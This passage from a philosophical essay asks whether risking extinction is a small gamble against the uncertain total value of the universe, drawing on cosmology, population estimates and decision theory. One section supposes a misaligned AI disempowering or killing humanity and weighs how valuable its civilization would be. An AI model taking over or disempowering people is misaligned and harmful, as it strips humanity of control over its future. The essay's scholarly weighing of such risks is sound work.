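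Now suppose this agent is uncertain about the background, which has a Laplace distribution centred on 1000a with a scale of 1000a. The total then has about an 18% chance of being negative. The even chance is worth 0.4999a, the same as for the logarithmic agent with a known background of 1000a. A large background alone did not change the function's curvature, but adding uncertainty of the same order removed nearly all of the curvature's effect. This agrees with the bound on U derived above, which applies to any increasing function whose average is finite.

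Forethought's essay finds any meaningful lower bound implausible. If we add up goods and bads before applying the function, an agent in a world close to the lower bound may accept a 50-50 gamble between vast further suffering and just enough good to offset the existing suffering. But the result for a wide background doesn't depend on a lower bound. If we replace the lower half of the function with a straight line, so that each additional unit of suffering counts equally, the even chance is still worth 0.4999a.

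### Can intuitions about one solar system set the bound?

It is hard to see how we could use our intuitions to work out the shape of a value function at the scale of the universe. People who favour a bound often do so because they would rather have the common-sense utopia than a tiny chance of something far larger. Suppose we set the bound to match this intuition, so that the utopia alone would bring an otherwise empty world halfway to the maximum. For the exponential function, K is then about 1.4 times the value of the utopia. If the best future uses 10^22 stars as well as the utopia uses one, it is worth 10^22 utopias, so K is tiny compared with the value at stake.

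The function v/(v + K) matches the same intuition if we set K to one utopia. In an empty universe, the certain utopia is better than the 0.001% chance of the best future under both this function and the exponential one. If the rest of the universe is known to contain the value of 10^30 utopias, the utopia is still better under the exponential function, but under v/(v + K) the gamble is better by a factor of about 10^17, just as it would be on a linear view.

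If the intuition is about an otherwise empty universe, it isn't enough on its own to choose between these functions, because they agree there. If it is about the universe we live in, with all its other inhabitants, it counts against the assumption that curvature fades. Someone who still prefers the certain utopia after learning that there are countless other civilizations has a reason to reject v/(v + K), while someone who changes their mind has a reason to accept it.

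A third option is to set K itself at a cosmic scale, such as 10^25 utopias. Either function would then be almost linear over humanity's whole future. But no intuition about a single solar system supports such a high figure, and the view would again imply choosing the tiny chance of the best future, which the bound was meant to avoid. Forethought's essay says that raising a bound on the difference humanity makes, in order to make a view more linear, leaves the view "particularly under-motivated", and the same seems true here.

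### How the argument could be defended

Little of the public discussion of the essay addresses this step. The closest exchange is in the comments on a summary by MacAskill and finm (2025), *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (finm is Moorhouse's username). OscarD suggested multiplying the average welfare of all individuals by a concave function of how many there are. MacAskill answered that such a view is linear in practice unless it concerns only the difference humanity makes.

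For this proposal, the answer holds even if the concave function is exponential. When a very large population already exists, adding people who are better off than average raises the average almost in proportion to how many are added. The exponential factor changes far less, so its change hardly matters. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove more generally that with a large enough background population, average utilitarianism and many other views agree with views that add up value. Size is enough in these cases because the views are structured so that their curvature fades, unlike that of the exponential function of total value.

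Moral uncertainty can also justify refusing such a gamble. In an example from Forethought's essay, someone gives equal credence to three moral views, two bounded and one unbounded. The bounded views score the common-sense utopia at 0.8, while the unbounded view scores it at 0.0001. If all three score extinction at 0 and the best future at 1, the utopia's average score is about 0.53, so this person wouldn't give it up for a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction.

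But Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of averaging because it makes each view's influence depend on the size of the affectable universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On this method, that discovery should have cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it was. Under the methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible, unbounded views have more influence than bounded ones over choices between options better than extinction. They draw no strong conclusion from this, because comparing value across moral theories is so difficult. Even if they are right, this defence only reduces the influence of cautious views on the final decision. It does not show that those views are linear in practice.

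The best defence, I think, would be to replace step 5 with an appeal to uncertainty.

Steps 2 and 3 supply much of what the repaired argument needs. Tarsney knows of no cosmologist who has proposed an upper limit on the size of the universe, so learning that it is vast still leaves us very unsure of its total value. If the spread of that uncertainty is large compared with humanity's stake, and the tails are large in both directions, then step 6 follows for every increasing function with a finite expectation, whether or not its curvature fades. The repaired argument therefore no longer needs a premise about the shape of anyone's values at cosmic scale. It does need the stake to be small compared with the spread, and we cannot establish that from the number of other civilizations without some account of how unsure we are about them.

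## What extinction or AI takeover puts at stake

The stake for a whole civilization depends on how good the best future could be and what would happen if things went wrong. Published estimates of the number of future lives differ by more than 40 orders of magnitude. Many writers assign the bad outcome a value of zero, which suits a lifeless Earth better than one controlled by AI.

### How many lives the future could hold

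If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, about 10^17 people would live on Earth over the next billion years. Tarsney and Thomas use this estimate for a future in which the population stays near its current size until the planet becomes uninhabitable.

Even this estimate may be too high. David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that most demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 and then decline. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and no more than 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

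A civilization that spreads to other stars could be far larger. Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives comes from dividing an estimated 10^54 years of human-like experience by 100 years per life. The estimate is so large in great part because it assumes digital minds. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) compares two ways of settling space. In the "Space Opera" scenario, people live on Earth-like planets, and the average star supports 300 million of them at a time. In the "Dyson Spheres" scenario, structures around each star capture its energy to run simulated minds, and the average star supports the equivalent of 10^25 happy human lives. The same star supports about 3 × 10^16 times as much value in the "Dyson Spheres" scenario as in "Space Opera".

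The table lists these futures with two intermediate estimates that Thorstad takes from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. The fifth row is an illustrative calculation that multiplies Tarsney's 300 million people per star by the 10^22 stars we could affect.

| Future | Assumptions | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking population | 1.66 births per woman | 2–3 × 10^10 |
| Earth-bound | 10^10 people at a time for a billion years | 10^17 |
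| Solar system | 10^19 lives per century for 10^8 centuries | 10^27 |
| Milky Way | 10^25 lives per century for 10^11 centuries | 10^36 |
| All affectable stars, biological people | 3 × 10^8 people per star for ten billion years | 3 × 10^38 |
| Interstellar, digital minds | 10^54 years of experience | 10^52 |

The value of the future also depends on how good the lives in it are. MacAskill thinks that if we survive, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a future's value may be the product of many factors, so one serious flaw could remove most of its value. For example, if there are five factors and a future achieves 60% of what is possible on each, it has about 8% of the best future's value.

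People may not notice that most of the future's potential value has been lost. Suppose a civilization uses its stars to support minds that live in constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or autonomy. This could be close to the best possible use of the stars if only conscious experience matters, but it could waste almost all of their potential value if those other goods matter too.

The stake depends on the value of the best outcome, not a typical one. If a typical interstellar future is worth 10^52 ordinary lives and is a tenth as good as the best, the stake is 10^53 lives. It could be much larger if the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most others. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) concludes that this idea is not an adequate reason to expect futures to be either nearly worthless or extremely good. But an agent who gives the idea some credence still has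 to allow for a larger stake.

### What could follow extinction

If humans went extinct, another species or aliens might still settle our part of the universe. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that if most other mammals survived, another species would be more likely than not to rebuild civilization. If no species did so, it puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle the region at about 50%.

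If both chances are 50%, the region stays empty only a quarter of the time. If the replacements would on average be as good as we are, they reduce the expected loss from extinction by 75%, which matches Forethought's example.

The possibility of replacement does not make the stake smaller, however. The region could still stay empty, in which case extinction would lose the whole value of the human future. A replacement civilization could also be worse than nothing, which would make the stake larger than that value. The possibility of replacement therefore makes extinction a gamble rather than a certain loss, with a better average outcome but at least as wide a range of outcomes.

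If humanity goes extinct, aliens might settle our region instead. They are more likely to reach it if civilizations are common, so the loss from extinction tends to be largest in a universe with few other civilizations. The loss is therefore not independent of the value of the rest of the universe, and the near-expected-value results, which assume independence, no longer apply in their simple form.

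### What could follow a takeover

Forethought notes that an AI that disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilization, even if it killed everyone first. To call a takeover bad for the long run, one therefore has to believe that this civilization would be worse than one under human control, not just that some civilization is better than none.

Let h be the value of the best human future, and let extinction with no replacement be worth zero. If a takeover leads to a future worth 0.4h, a civilization can lose at most 0.6h. If it leads to a future worth −h, the civilization can lose as much as 2h.

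The stake could be larger still, because many people think suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. After allowing for moral uncertainty, MacAskill tentatively estimates that it counts for about four to ten times as much. If an AI used all the resources to produce suffering as intense as the happiness in the best future, the stake would be between 5h and 11h. MacAskill expects such outcomes to be less common than missed opportunities to create good ones, but that doesn't change the size of the stake.

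Replacing extinction with takeover shows how this affects the civilization's choice. As before, the safe course is worth h/2 and the gamble is worth h if it succeeds. The background has a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10h. The figures are illustrative and follow from the earlier threshold formula.

| Value of the future after a takeover | Stake | Highest chance of takeover a risk-neutral agent accepts | Chance of takeover below which the gamble dominates |
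|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4h | 0.6h | 83.3% | 82.9% |
| 0 | h | 50% | 48.8% |
| −h | 2h | 25% | 23.2% |
| −10h | 11h | 4.5% | 2.6% |

In the first three rows, even the most cautious agent must accept nearly as much risk as a risk-neutral one. Extinction is therefore a small gamble against this background. But if a takeover could be as bad as in the last row, a cautious agent can limit the risk to little more than half of what a risk-neutral agent would accept, even with the same background.

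### Would an AI's future be worth anything?

MacAskill treats misaligned AI takeover, like extinction, as an outcome of roughly zero value. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a possible takeover in which nobody dies. A superintelligent AI preserves humans as we preserve giant pandas, but creates a future of almost no value.

Others doubt that a future controlled by unaligned AI would have so little value. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 forum post, argues that work on aligning AI with human aims has no clear value for a total utilitarian. If satisfying preferences is what matters, an AI civilization that satisfies its own might be as valuable as ours. The post concedes that this argument is much weaker if alignment makes future beings more likely to be conscious, but says this claim needs evidence.

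A critic in the same discussion replies that most of the future's value will come from lives that someone creates deliberately, after long reflection, because those lives are good, and that little will come from the beings who keep an economy running. If so, the value of a future controlled by AI depends mainly on what the AI would choose to create. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that a society run by AI systems might be nearly as good as possible if those systems found the right moral view and acted on it. But greater intelligence alone wouldn't guarantee that they did. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of an immortal dictator who learns what is morally valuable and doesn't care, and an AI in permanent control could be just as indifferent.

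Maxime Riche argues that if we can't predict how human and alien civilizations differ, we should expect the same value from either, but that misaligned AIs don't come from the same distribution. Riche considers releasing one strongly negative. The difference in origin shows that an estimate for evolved civilizations needn't hold for AIs, but we need a further argument to show that the value for AIs is lower.

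In its essay, Forethought disputes the view that extinction and AI takeover are the only events whose long-run effects we can judge. If we can tell that an AI civilization would be worse than a human one, it is unclear why we couldn't also compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. Forethought argues that human-led futures probably also differ dramatically in value, against the objection that they resemble one another far more than they resemble an AI-led future.

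These arguments are mostly about how good an AI's future would be on average, and none of them rules out a future that is worthless, good or terrible. An agent who is unsure which side is right therefore has more at stake than the value of a good human future. Only someone confident that an AI's future would be better than nothing has less than that at stake.

### Expected size and possible size

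Thorstad argues that common estimates greatly exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. One reason is that they leave out what Thorstad calls background risk, the risk from all the other catastrophes that could still happen (unrelated to background value). If the risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity can expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is only four at a risk of 20%. Bostrom's modest scenario of a billion people on Earth for a billion years would contain 10^16 lives if nothing went wrong, but at this risk the expected number is only four billion.

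Thorstad also objects that estimates often treat a reduction in total risk over all time as a reduction in this century's risk. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must average no more than about two in a million per century, far below the 15 to 20% that many longtermists estimate for this century.

Tarsney's model applies a similar discount. Even if we prevent extinction now, a later catastrophe could still destroy civilization, or another civilization could have replaced ours had we died out. Either event ends the difference we made. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the probability that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt). In a model where civilization spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, raising the rate from one event per 100 million years to one per century cuts the expected value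 of reducing extinction risk by nearly 19 orders of magnitude.

These discounts lower the expected size of the future, but they don't rule out a vast one. If we knew that the risk would always be 20% per century, we could ignore the possibility of lasting a billion years, since its chance would be about one in 10^969,000. But we don't know this. Suppose we give a 1% chance to the risk soon falling to one in ten million per century and staying there. The chance of lasting a billion years is then about 0.4%. With ten billion people alive at a time, the expected number of future lives rises from 4 × 10^10 under a constant 20% risk to about 6 × 10^14. Thorstad mostly sets aside the time of perils hypothesis, the idea that risk will soon fall permanently.

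Tarsney finds that small probabilities have the same effect. In the model, a million-dollar grant to reduce existential risk has 47 times the expected value of one for public health, even if civilization has only a one in 1,000 chance of spreading to the stars and, if it does, only a one in 1,000 chance of being very stable. Without the chance of stability, the existential risk grant has less than one ten-thousandth of the expected value of the public health grant.

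The expected value of the future isn't enough to determine whether a gamble is small. For example, suppose the background has a Laplace distribution with scale ρ, and the best future has a 1% chance of being worth 10ρ and a 99% chance of being worth only ρ/1000. Its expected value is then about ρ/10. The safe course again secures half of whatever the best future would have been worth.

If the best future were certain to be worth ρ/10, the gamble would dominate once its chance of success p exceeded 0.512. To see what the uncertainty changes, consider targets far below the centre of the background. The chance of missing them is proportional to E[e^(−X/ρ)], where X is the value the option adds. The gamble can dominate only if this quantity is no larger for the gamble than for the safe course:

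p × M(1) + (1 − p) ≤ M(1/2),

where M(k) = 0.01e^(−10k) + 0.99e^(−k/1000) is the quantity for an option that secures a fraction k of the best future. Solving for p gives a threshold of at least 0.949.

The threshold is so high because of the worlds in which the future is vast. In those worlds, the safe course adds 5ρ, which is enough to lift the world above almost any low target. Another 5ρ therefore does little more for a pessimist, while extinction would lose the entire first 5ρ.

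The threshold still depends on the probability of a vast future. If that probability were one in a million instead of 1%, it would raise the threshold only to about 0.501. Its effect depends on how it compares with the value of an ordinary future as a fraction of ρ, which here is one in 1,000. Thorstad's corrections can therefore make the civilization's gamble small, but only if they leave the probability of a vast future much lower than one in 1,000.

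### If the future's value has no limit

Wilkinson gives a reason to think that the range may have no end. If life survives to a date so distant that our evidence tells us almost nothing about what happens afterwards, it may live in many separate clusters. The accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually carry these so far apart that a disaster in one could never reach the others. Each cluster might die out or found a new one, and Wilkinson assumes that founding a new one is at least as likely as dying out.

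The more clusters there are, the less likely they are all to die out, so a few possible futures are enormously larger than the rest. They may be good or bad, depending on what life in the clusters is like. Wilkinson represents the result with a simplified distribution, the Aquila game, whose probability density for a value v is

c / (b + |v|^(3/2)),

where b and c are positive constants. Far from zero, the probability that the size of v exceeds x falls only as 1/√x. Outcomes 100 times as large are therefore only ten times less likely, and each hundredfold step outwards contributes ten times as much to the expected value as the step before. The good outcomes add up to infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, so the future has no expected value, even though every possible outcome is finite.

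One objection is that civilization can't keep growing forever. Wilkinson replies that this may well be true, but we don't know it. The Aquila game has no expected value, and if we give it any probability above zero, our overall distribution has none either. Another objection is that a disaster could strike every cluster at once, and Wilkinson similarly replies that we don't know whether such a disaster is physically possible. Counting the rest of the universe doesn't give the distribution an expected value unless the value elsewhere tends to be low exactly when ours is high, which we have no reason to expect.

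Expected value theory alone then doesn't determine whether reducing the risk of extinction is an improvement. A utility function that flattens out in both directions would avoid this problem, but Wilkinson prefers to keep risk neutrality and extend expected value theory to cover such comparisons.

The stake has no finite value in this case, because there is no best or worst outcome to measure it between. We could instead call a gamble small if the future's median value is small compared with the spread of the background. Suppose the future has Wilkinson's upper tail but can never be worse than extinction. The safe course halves the value of every outcome, which divides the chance of exceeding any very high level by √2, while the gamble multiplies that chance by p. As a Laplace background widens, these two factors come to determine which option is more likely to exceed any target, not just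 a very high one. The gamble dominates if p is above a threshold that approaches 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the safe course dominates if p is below it.

With a wide background, cautious and bold agents still have almost no room to disagree, but they converge on a threshold of 0.71 instead of 0.5. If the future's value has a limit far below the background's spread, the threshold goes back to 0.5.

If the future can also be terrible, with a lower tail of the same shape as the upper one, even this agreement disappears. The gamble makes both extremely high and extremely low totals more likely when p is above 0.71, and the safe course does so when p is below 0.71, so neither option dominates, however wide the Laplace background is. Whether an existential gamble can be small may therefore depend on whether there is a firm limit to what anything starting from Earth could ever reach and use.

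## Humanity's whole future against the rest of the universe

On present understanding, the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much of it humanity could affect. Nothing that leaves Earth, even at the speed of light, will ever reach most galaxies. The accessible universe, the part that something starting from here could reach, contains about 20 billion galaxies. If this limit holds, no choice that people could realistically face would affect anything beyond those galaxies, so the stake is at most the difference between the best and the worst that anyone could make of them.

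### How much lies out of reach

According to Tarsney and Thomas, the observable universe, from which light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang, contains about 400 billion galaxies, 20 times as many as the accessible universe. The whole universe must be larger still. If space curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere, the universe is finite, and the more gently space curves, the larger the universe is. Astronomers have not established any such curvature, so any curvature must be slight, which sets a minimum size for a finite universe. Tarsney and Thomas put that minimum at 7.7 times the size of the observable universe, or 154 times the size of the accessible part.

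The figure of 7.7 appears to be much too low. Its source is Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2011), *Applications of Bayesian model averaging to the curvature and size*, which concluded with 99% confidence that the universe contains at least 251 "Hubble spheres". The paper defines a Hubble sphere by the particle horizon, the edge of the observable universe, about 46 billion light years away. Its minimum is therefore 251 observable universes, or about 5,000 accessible ones. The figure of 7.7 seems to be based on another common definition, a sphere with a radius of about 14 billion light years, since 251 of those would fill between seven and eight observable universes. The paper's limit on curvature supports the larger reading, because the most sharply curved closed universe it allows has more than 100 times the volume of the observable part.

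Their minimum partly results from averaging over several cosmological models, including flat ones of infinite size. Newer data support a higher minimum without this averaging. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) measures how the universe has expanded by mapping galaxies and distant gas. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines DESI's measurements with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can see, and reports a curvature parameter Ω_K of 0.0021 ± 0.0011. A negative value would mean a closed, finite universe. If space has the simplest overall shape, a value of zero (flat space) or above (open space) means the universe is infinite.

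The data therefore slightly favour an infinite universe, but are consistent with a flat one. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) reports the same mild preference in several recent analyses. According to *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026), some earlier data from the Planck satellite, taken alone, favoured a closed (finite) universe by more than three standard deviations, but most combinations of Planck data with other surveys are compatible with flatness.

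We can get a minimum size from the DESI estimate by supposing that the true value lies three standard deviations below it, at about −0.0012. The whole universe would then be about 3,400 times as large as the observable part and 68,000 times as large as the accessible part, by the standard formula for the volume of a closed space. Many theories of the early universe imply a far larger universe. Tarsney mentions a lower bound of 10^(10^(10^122)) Hubble volumes, which the physicist Don Page extrapolated from one such theory without fully endorsing it.

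### Animals and civilizations

All this space adds to the background only if it contains something of value or disvalue. Tarsney and Thomas are highly confident that the background population is at least several orders of magnitude larger than the ten billion or so people alive today. They suggest, with much less confidence, that it may also be orders of magnitude larger than the whole population of the future we can affect.

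The first claim depends only on the history of life on Earth. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10^11 wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 6.6 × 10^17 mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. Both estimates are deliberately low, but they far exceed the number of humans who have ever lived, which is about 10^11.

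Uncertainty about the value of past animals' lives might alone make a modest human future a small stake. If people stay on Earth for a billion years, about 10^17 future lives are at stake. Suppose an agent counts all vertebrates and is unsure whether their lives were good on balance, with quartiles for the value of the average life at −0.01 and 0.01 of a good human life. The spread in its estimate of their total value is then about 10^19 human lives, 100 times the stake. But the result depends heavily on how much animals count. If we weight them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, Tarsney and Thomas's count of past mammals falls to the equivalent of about 10^13 humans, one ten-thousandth of the stake.

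Past animals on Earth are negligible in number compared with an interstellar future of 10^52 human lives, and animals elsewhere would not make up the difference. Suppose that each of the 10^22 stars in the accessible universe had a planet with as many vertebrates in its history as Earth, and that the whole universe were 154 times as large as the accessible part and just as full. It would contain about 8 × 10^44 animals, and the human lives at stake would still outnumber them by more than ten million to one. Using the larger minimum size for the universe from the DESI data reduces that ratio to about 30,000 to one.

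So if our future could be as large as Bostrom estimates, the background is comparable only if civilizations elsewhere also grow enormous, or if the universe is far larger than the minimum. If there are many spacefaring civilizations, Tarsney and Thomas expect at least 99% of them to be inaccessible to us. They call the existence of such civilizations entirely speculative, which is why they have so little confidence in their second claim.

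Their second claim is also about the number of beings, because that number matters for the average-based views they study. For an agent who cares about total value, we still have to use the number of beings to estimate the spread of possible total value.

### From size to spread

Suppose, for illustration, that the universe is 154 times as large as the accessible part, leaving 153 other regions the size of ours. Each contains exactly one civilization, whose future is equally likely to be worth a or nothing. If the outcomes are independent, each region contributes a²/4 to the variance of the total value. The standard deviation is therefore a × √153 / 2, or about 6.2a, and the interquartile range is about 8.3a.

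This is just short of the tenfold benchmark, but the benchmark was based on large tails, and this background has thin ones. The background's value always lies between zero and 153a. Taken literally, it also comes only in whole multiples of a, which alone prevents the gamble from ever dominating. If the other regions contain exactly 70 successful civilizations, the safe course is certain to bring the total to 70.5a, while the gamble reaches that total only with probability p.

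Some successful futures would be better than others, which would blur these steps into something close to a normal distribution. Suppose an agent ignores levels more than six standard deviations below the centre, which together have a probability of about one in a billion. The agent can then treat the background roughly as a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1.03a, and has to take the civilization's gamble only if the chance of success is above about 0.62. With 68,000 regions, the threshold falls to about 0.506.

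Independent outcomes partly cancel out, so their combined spread grows only with the square root of their number. Tarsney makes the same point about the many ordinary choices other people will face, and adds that a long run of them cannot produce large tails on its own if each has a limited range of outcomes.

Uncertainty that all the civilizations share doesn't cancel out. Suppose we don't know the average value of their futures, and it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *a*. A high average adds value in every region at once, so the spread of the total is *a*/2 times the number of civilizations.

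| Basis for the minimum size | Other regions | Spread if outcomes are independent | Spread if all share an unknown average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney and Thomas | 153 | 8a | 77a |
| Vardanyan and colleagues, as corrected above | about 5,000 | 48a | 2,500a |
| DESI and the microwave background | about 68,000 | 180a | 34,000a |

A small shared uncertainty about the average can contribute as much spread as all the independent uncertainty together. This takes a standard deviation of about 0.04a with 153 regions, and 0.002a with 68,000.

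We might be wrong about all of these civilizations at once, because we don't know how hard it is to survive dangerous technologies, or whether competition tends to drive out whatever makes life worth living. Tarsney and Thomas write that if advanced alien civilizations make up most of the background population, its average welfare could be very high, very low or anything in between.

But many of these reasons apply to us too, so the background and our own gamble are not independent. Suppose every civilization has the same chance of success, and we think this chance is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. Our gamble then has a 60% chance of success overall. With 5,000 other civilizations, the background is worth about 2,000a or about 4,000a, so the spread is roughly 2,000 times the stake. Our choice can affect whether the world reaches a target of 2,000a only if the background is near 2,000a.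 In that case our gamble has a 40% chance of success, so it makes the world less likely to reach the target than the safe course does. A cautious agent can therefore refuse the gamble even though the stake is tiny compared with the spread. When the background is very wide, dominance requires success to be more likely than failure at every level of background value.

Shared uncertainty about whether such futures are good at all is a bigger problem. Suppose that civilizations everywhere fill their regions with digital minds, and that the lives of these minds, including those our descendants would create, may be worse than nothing. If they are, then in a world with a very low total value, our own success would also add suffering. An agent who cares mainly about avoiding terrible totals therefore has a reason to prefer whichever option creates fewer minds, however widely the possible totals are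 spread.

Uncertainty about the rest of the universe makes our stake small only if it tells us little about our own prospects. Uncertainty about the size of the universe or how often life begins is a good example, as long as neither affects our estimate of those prospects. Uncertainty about what aliens typically value also helps if alien values are a poor guide to ours. It helps less under Maxime Riche's assumption that we should expect the same value from human and alien civilizations, because the more we judge our prospects by theirs, the less independent the value of the rest of the universe is from the value of our future.

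### Do the arguments for large tails hold at this scale?

Tarsney gives three arguments that our uncertainty about the total value of the universe has large tails. These arguments are enough for choices about a few lives, where even a modest spread is far larger than the stake. For a whole civilization, we also need to know whether the density changes slowly over a distance of *a*.

The first argument appeals to how little we know. If our probability distribution over the universe's total value did not have large tails, we would have to assign neighbouring hypotheses increasingly different probabilities as the totals became more extreme. For example, we might have to think the universe is vastly more likely to contain about −18,946,867,974,834 units of value than one unit less. Tarsney points out that we have no evidence to justify such confidence.

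This is convincing for neighbouring hypotheses that differ by one life, but tiny differences compound over an astronomical stake. Suppose each hypothesis is more probable than the next by only one part in 10^50. Nobody could notice or defend a difference so small, and the tails are large by Tarsney's definition. Over 10^52 lives, though, the density changes by a factor of e^100, or about 10^43. The Sufficiency Theorem would then guarantee dominance only if the chance of failure were less than one in 10^43.

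We can repair the argument by comparing hypotheses about the background that differ by the whole stake, which is the value of one of our best possible futures. It is hard to see what evidence could strongly favour a background worth 1,000 such futures over one worth 1,001. Near zero, however, we may well have such evidence. Someone who thinks life is extremely rare has reason to think the background is much more likely to be worth almost nothing than to be worth one or two such futures. The repaired argument therefore supports a probability density that changes slowly far from zero, but the density could still be steep near zero.

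Tarsney's second argument starts from the size of the universe. Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2009), in *How flat can you get?*, used what they call the astronomer's prior, a probability distribution that reflects only basic knowledge such as the age of the oldest objects. For a closed universe, it treats every size of the curvature parameter between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that the parameter is smaller than some value w is then proportional to w. The volume of a closed universe is proportional to w^(−3/2), because its radius grows as w^(−1/2) when w shrinks. Combining these gives

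P(volume > V) ∝ V^(−2/3).

A volume 1,000 times as large is therefore one-hundredth as likely to be exceeded, so the tail is much heavier than a Laplace distribution's.

Observations will change this prior, but they can't change its far tail, because small random variations in density hide any curvature parameter below about 10^−4. By the formula above, a parameter of that size corresponds to about 140,000 observable universes, so no measurement could tell us whether a universe larger than that is finite.

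Tarsney acknowledges that choosing a prior is fraught. But this part of the argument depends less on that choice than it seems to, because the same tail follows from any prior that gives curvatures very close to zero a positive and roughly constant density. An exponential tail would require a density that vanished extremely quickly as the curvature approached zero. That would be an odd prior to hold when every improvement in measurement has left zero among the plausible values.

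Tarsney assumes that larger universes do not have correspondingly fewer inhabitants per galaxy. That seems reasonable, since it is hard to see how life in one galaxy could depend on how far space extends beyond the horizon. On this assumption, the heavy tail in the universe's volume carries over to the background's value, and it does so in both directions because average welfare could be positive or negative.

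To illustrate how this model applies to a civilization's stake, suppose there is one other civilization in each region the size of ours, and that the number of regions is at least 153 and follows the tail above. Suppose also that the average value of their futures is uniformly distributed between −a and a and independent of our own prospects. The density of the background is then flat between −153a and 153a, and beyond that it falls in proportion to the distance from zero raised to the power −5/3. The background's interquartile range is about 400a. Even where the density is steepest, it changes by only about 1% over a distance of a, so the Sufficiency Theorem guarantees that the civilization's gamble dominates once its chance of success is above 0.503.

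The second argument therefore holds at this scale if there are enough civilizations. Suppose only one region in 100 has a civilization. In the smallest universe the model allows, there would then be one or two others, and the spread would shrink to about 4a. The guarantee would start only at about 0.70, even if we ignored the chance that there are no others. With 68,000 regions as the minimum, there would still be hundreds of civilizations, and the guarantee would start barely above 0.5. The correction to the size of the universe therefore matters a good deal if civilizations are this rare.

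The third argument is that even a small credence in a heavy-tailed distribution gives us a heavy tail. If we are unsure which distribution is right and give some probability to several, the combined distribution has the tail of the heaviest-tailed one, because far enough out the others contribute almost nothing.

Giving some probability to a wide background isn't enough to give us a wide spread, as Tarsney notes when treating dispersion separately. Suppose the stake is a, and an agent is 99% confident in a Laplace background with a scale of a/10 and 1% confident in one with a scale of 100a. The combined distribution has the slowly falling tails of the wide one, but almost all its probability is near the centre, where its density falls by a factor of about 100,000 within a little more than one stake. The gamble dominates only if its chance of success is above about 0.993, the same threshold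 as for the narrow background alone. For a civilization, we therefore have to ask how much probability we give the wide model, as well as whether we give it any.

The value of each civilization's future may have a heavy tail, as in Wilkinson's Aquila game. If we apply that game to 153 other civilizations, their combined spread is no longer small, even if their futures are independent. The few most extreme outcomes determine the sum, and its spread grows roughly with the square of the number of civilizations, so 153 of them have about 23,000 times the spread of one. But our own future has the same tails. If it can be extremely bad as well as extremely good, adding other civilizations still doesn't make either option dominate.

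### If the universe is infinite

Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2009) estimated a 67% to 98% probability that the universe is spatially infinite, depending on the prior. That includes some probability that the universe is finite because, as Tarsney explains, they grouped finite universes too large to distinguish from a flat one with truly infinite ones. Even so, anyone who cares about the total value of the world has to take the possibility of an infinite universe seriously.

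An infinite universe seems at first to give the strongest reason to call our stake small. In the examples above, adding regions always increased the spread, whether or not the civilizations shared an unknown average. As the number of regions grows without limit, a becomes negligible compared with the spread. Tarsney and Thomas find it natural to say that we are already in the limiting case of their results if we can affect only a finite part of an infinite universe. But they warn that it is unclear how to define average welfare in an infinite population.

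Totals have a similar problem. Suppose each region is as likely to add an amount of value a to the world as to subtract it. After 10,000 regions, the running total is typically around 100a above or below zero, and after a million it is around 1,000a. The total never converges, so we can't call any amount the value of the whole. Counting the regions in another order could also give a different running total throughout. If good regions were more common than bad ones, the total would instead grow to infinity, and adding our future would make no difference.

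Tarsney shows that we can still use dominance to choose between options if we give some probability to a finite universe. In one example, the world has a 45% chance of being infinitely good, a 45% chance of being infinitely bad and a 10% chance of being finite. If it is finite, one option is worth 10 and the other is worth 11. Neither has a defined expected value, but the second dominates because it is better in the finite case and equally good in the others. The same holds if the world most likely contains infinite amounts of both good and bad, as long as we treat the value of such a world as incomparable with any finite amount.

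On this approach, infinite worlds drop out of the comparison because they contribute equally to each option's chance of reaching any finite target. Whether one option dominates depends only on the background we would expect if the universe were finite. Our measure of smallness doesn't reflect this. In Tarsney's example, the 25th percentile of total value is minus infinity and the 75th is plus infinity, so the interquartile range is infinite and every finite stake counts as infinitely small. Yet if the finite background were a Laplace distribution with a scale of a/10, the civilization's gamble would need a 99.3% chance of success to dominate.

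An agent who followed this approach would base its choice entirely on the possibility that the universe is finite, however unlikely it thought that was. If the agent became certain that the universe was infinite, it could no longer use dominance to choose between saving a civilization and destroying it. Most people would take that as a sign that we need a better way to rank infinite worlds.

Tarsney and Thomas suggest comparing worlds that differ only in a finite part by ignoring everything they have in common. This gives the obvious answer that an infinite universe in which our civilization flourishes is better than the same universe in which it dies out. But it doesn't help us compare universes whose backgrounds differ everywhere, and the near-expected-value results depend on such comparisons.

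To see why, suppose we can rank only worlds with the same infinite background. Take any possible background, and ask how likely each option is to produce a world at least as good as that background plus a/2. If that background is the actual one, the safe course is certain to produce such a world, while the gamble does so with probability p. If the actual background is different, neither option produces a world that we can compare with the target. This restores the safe course's guarantee and puts the agent in the position of Methuselah without the box. The agent can be as cautious as it likes, even though it has no idea what most of the infinite universe contains.

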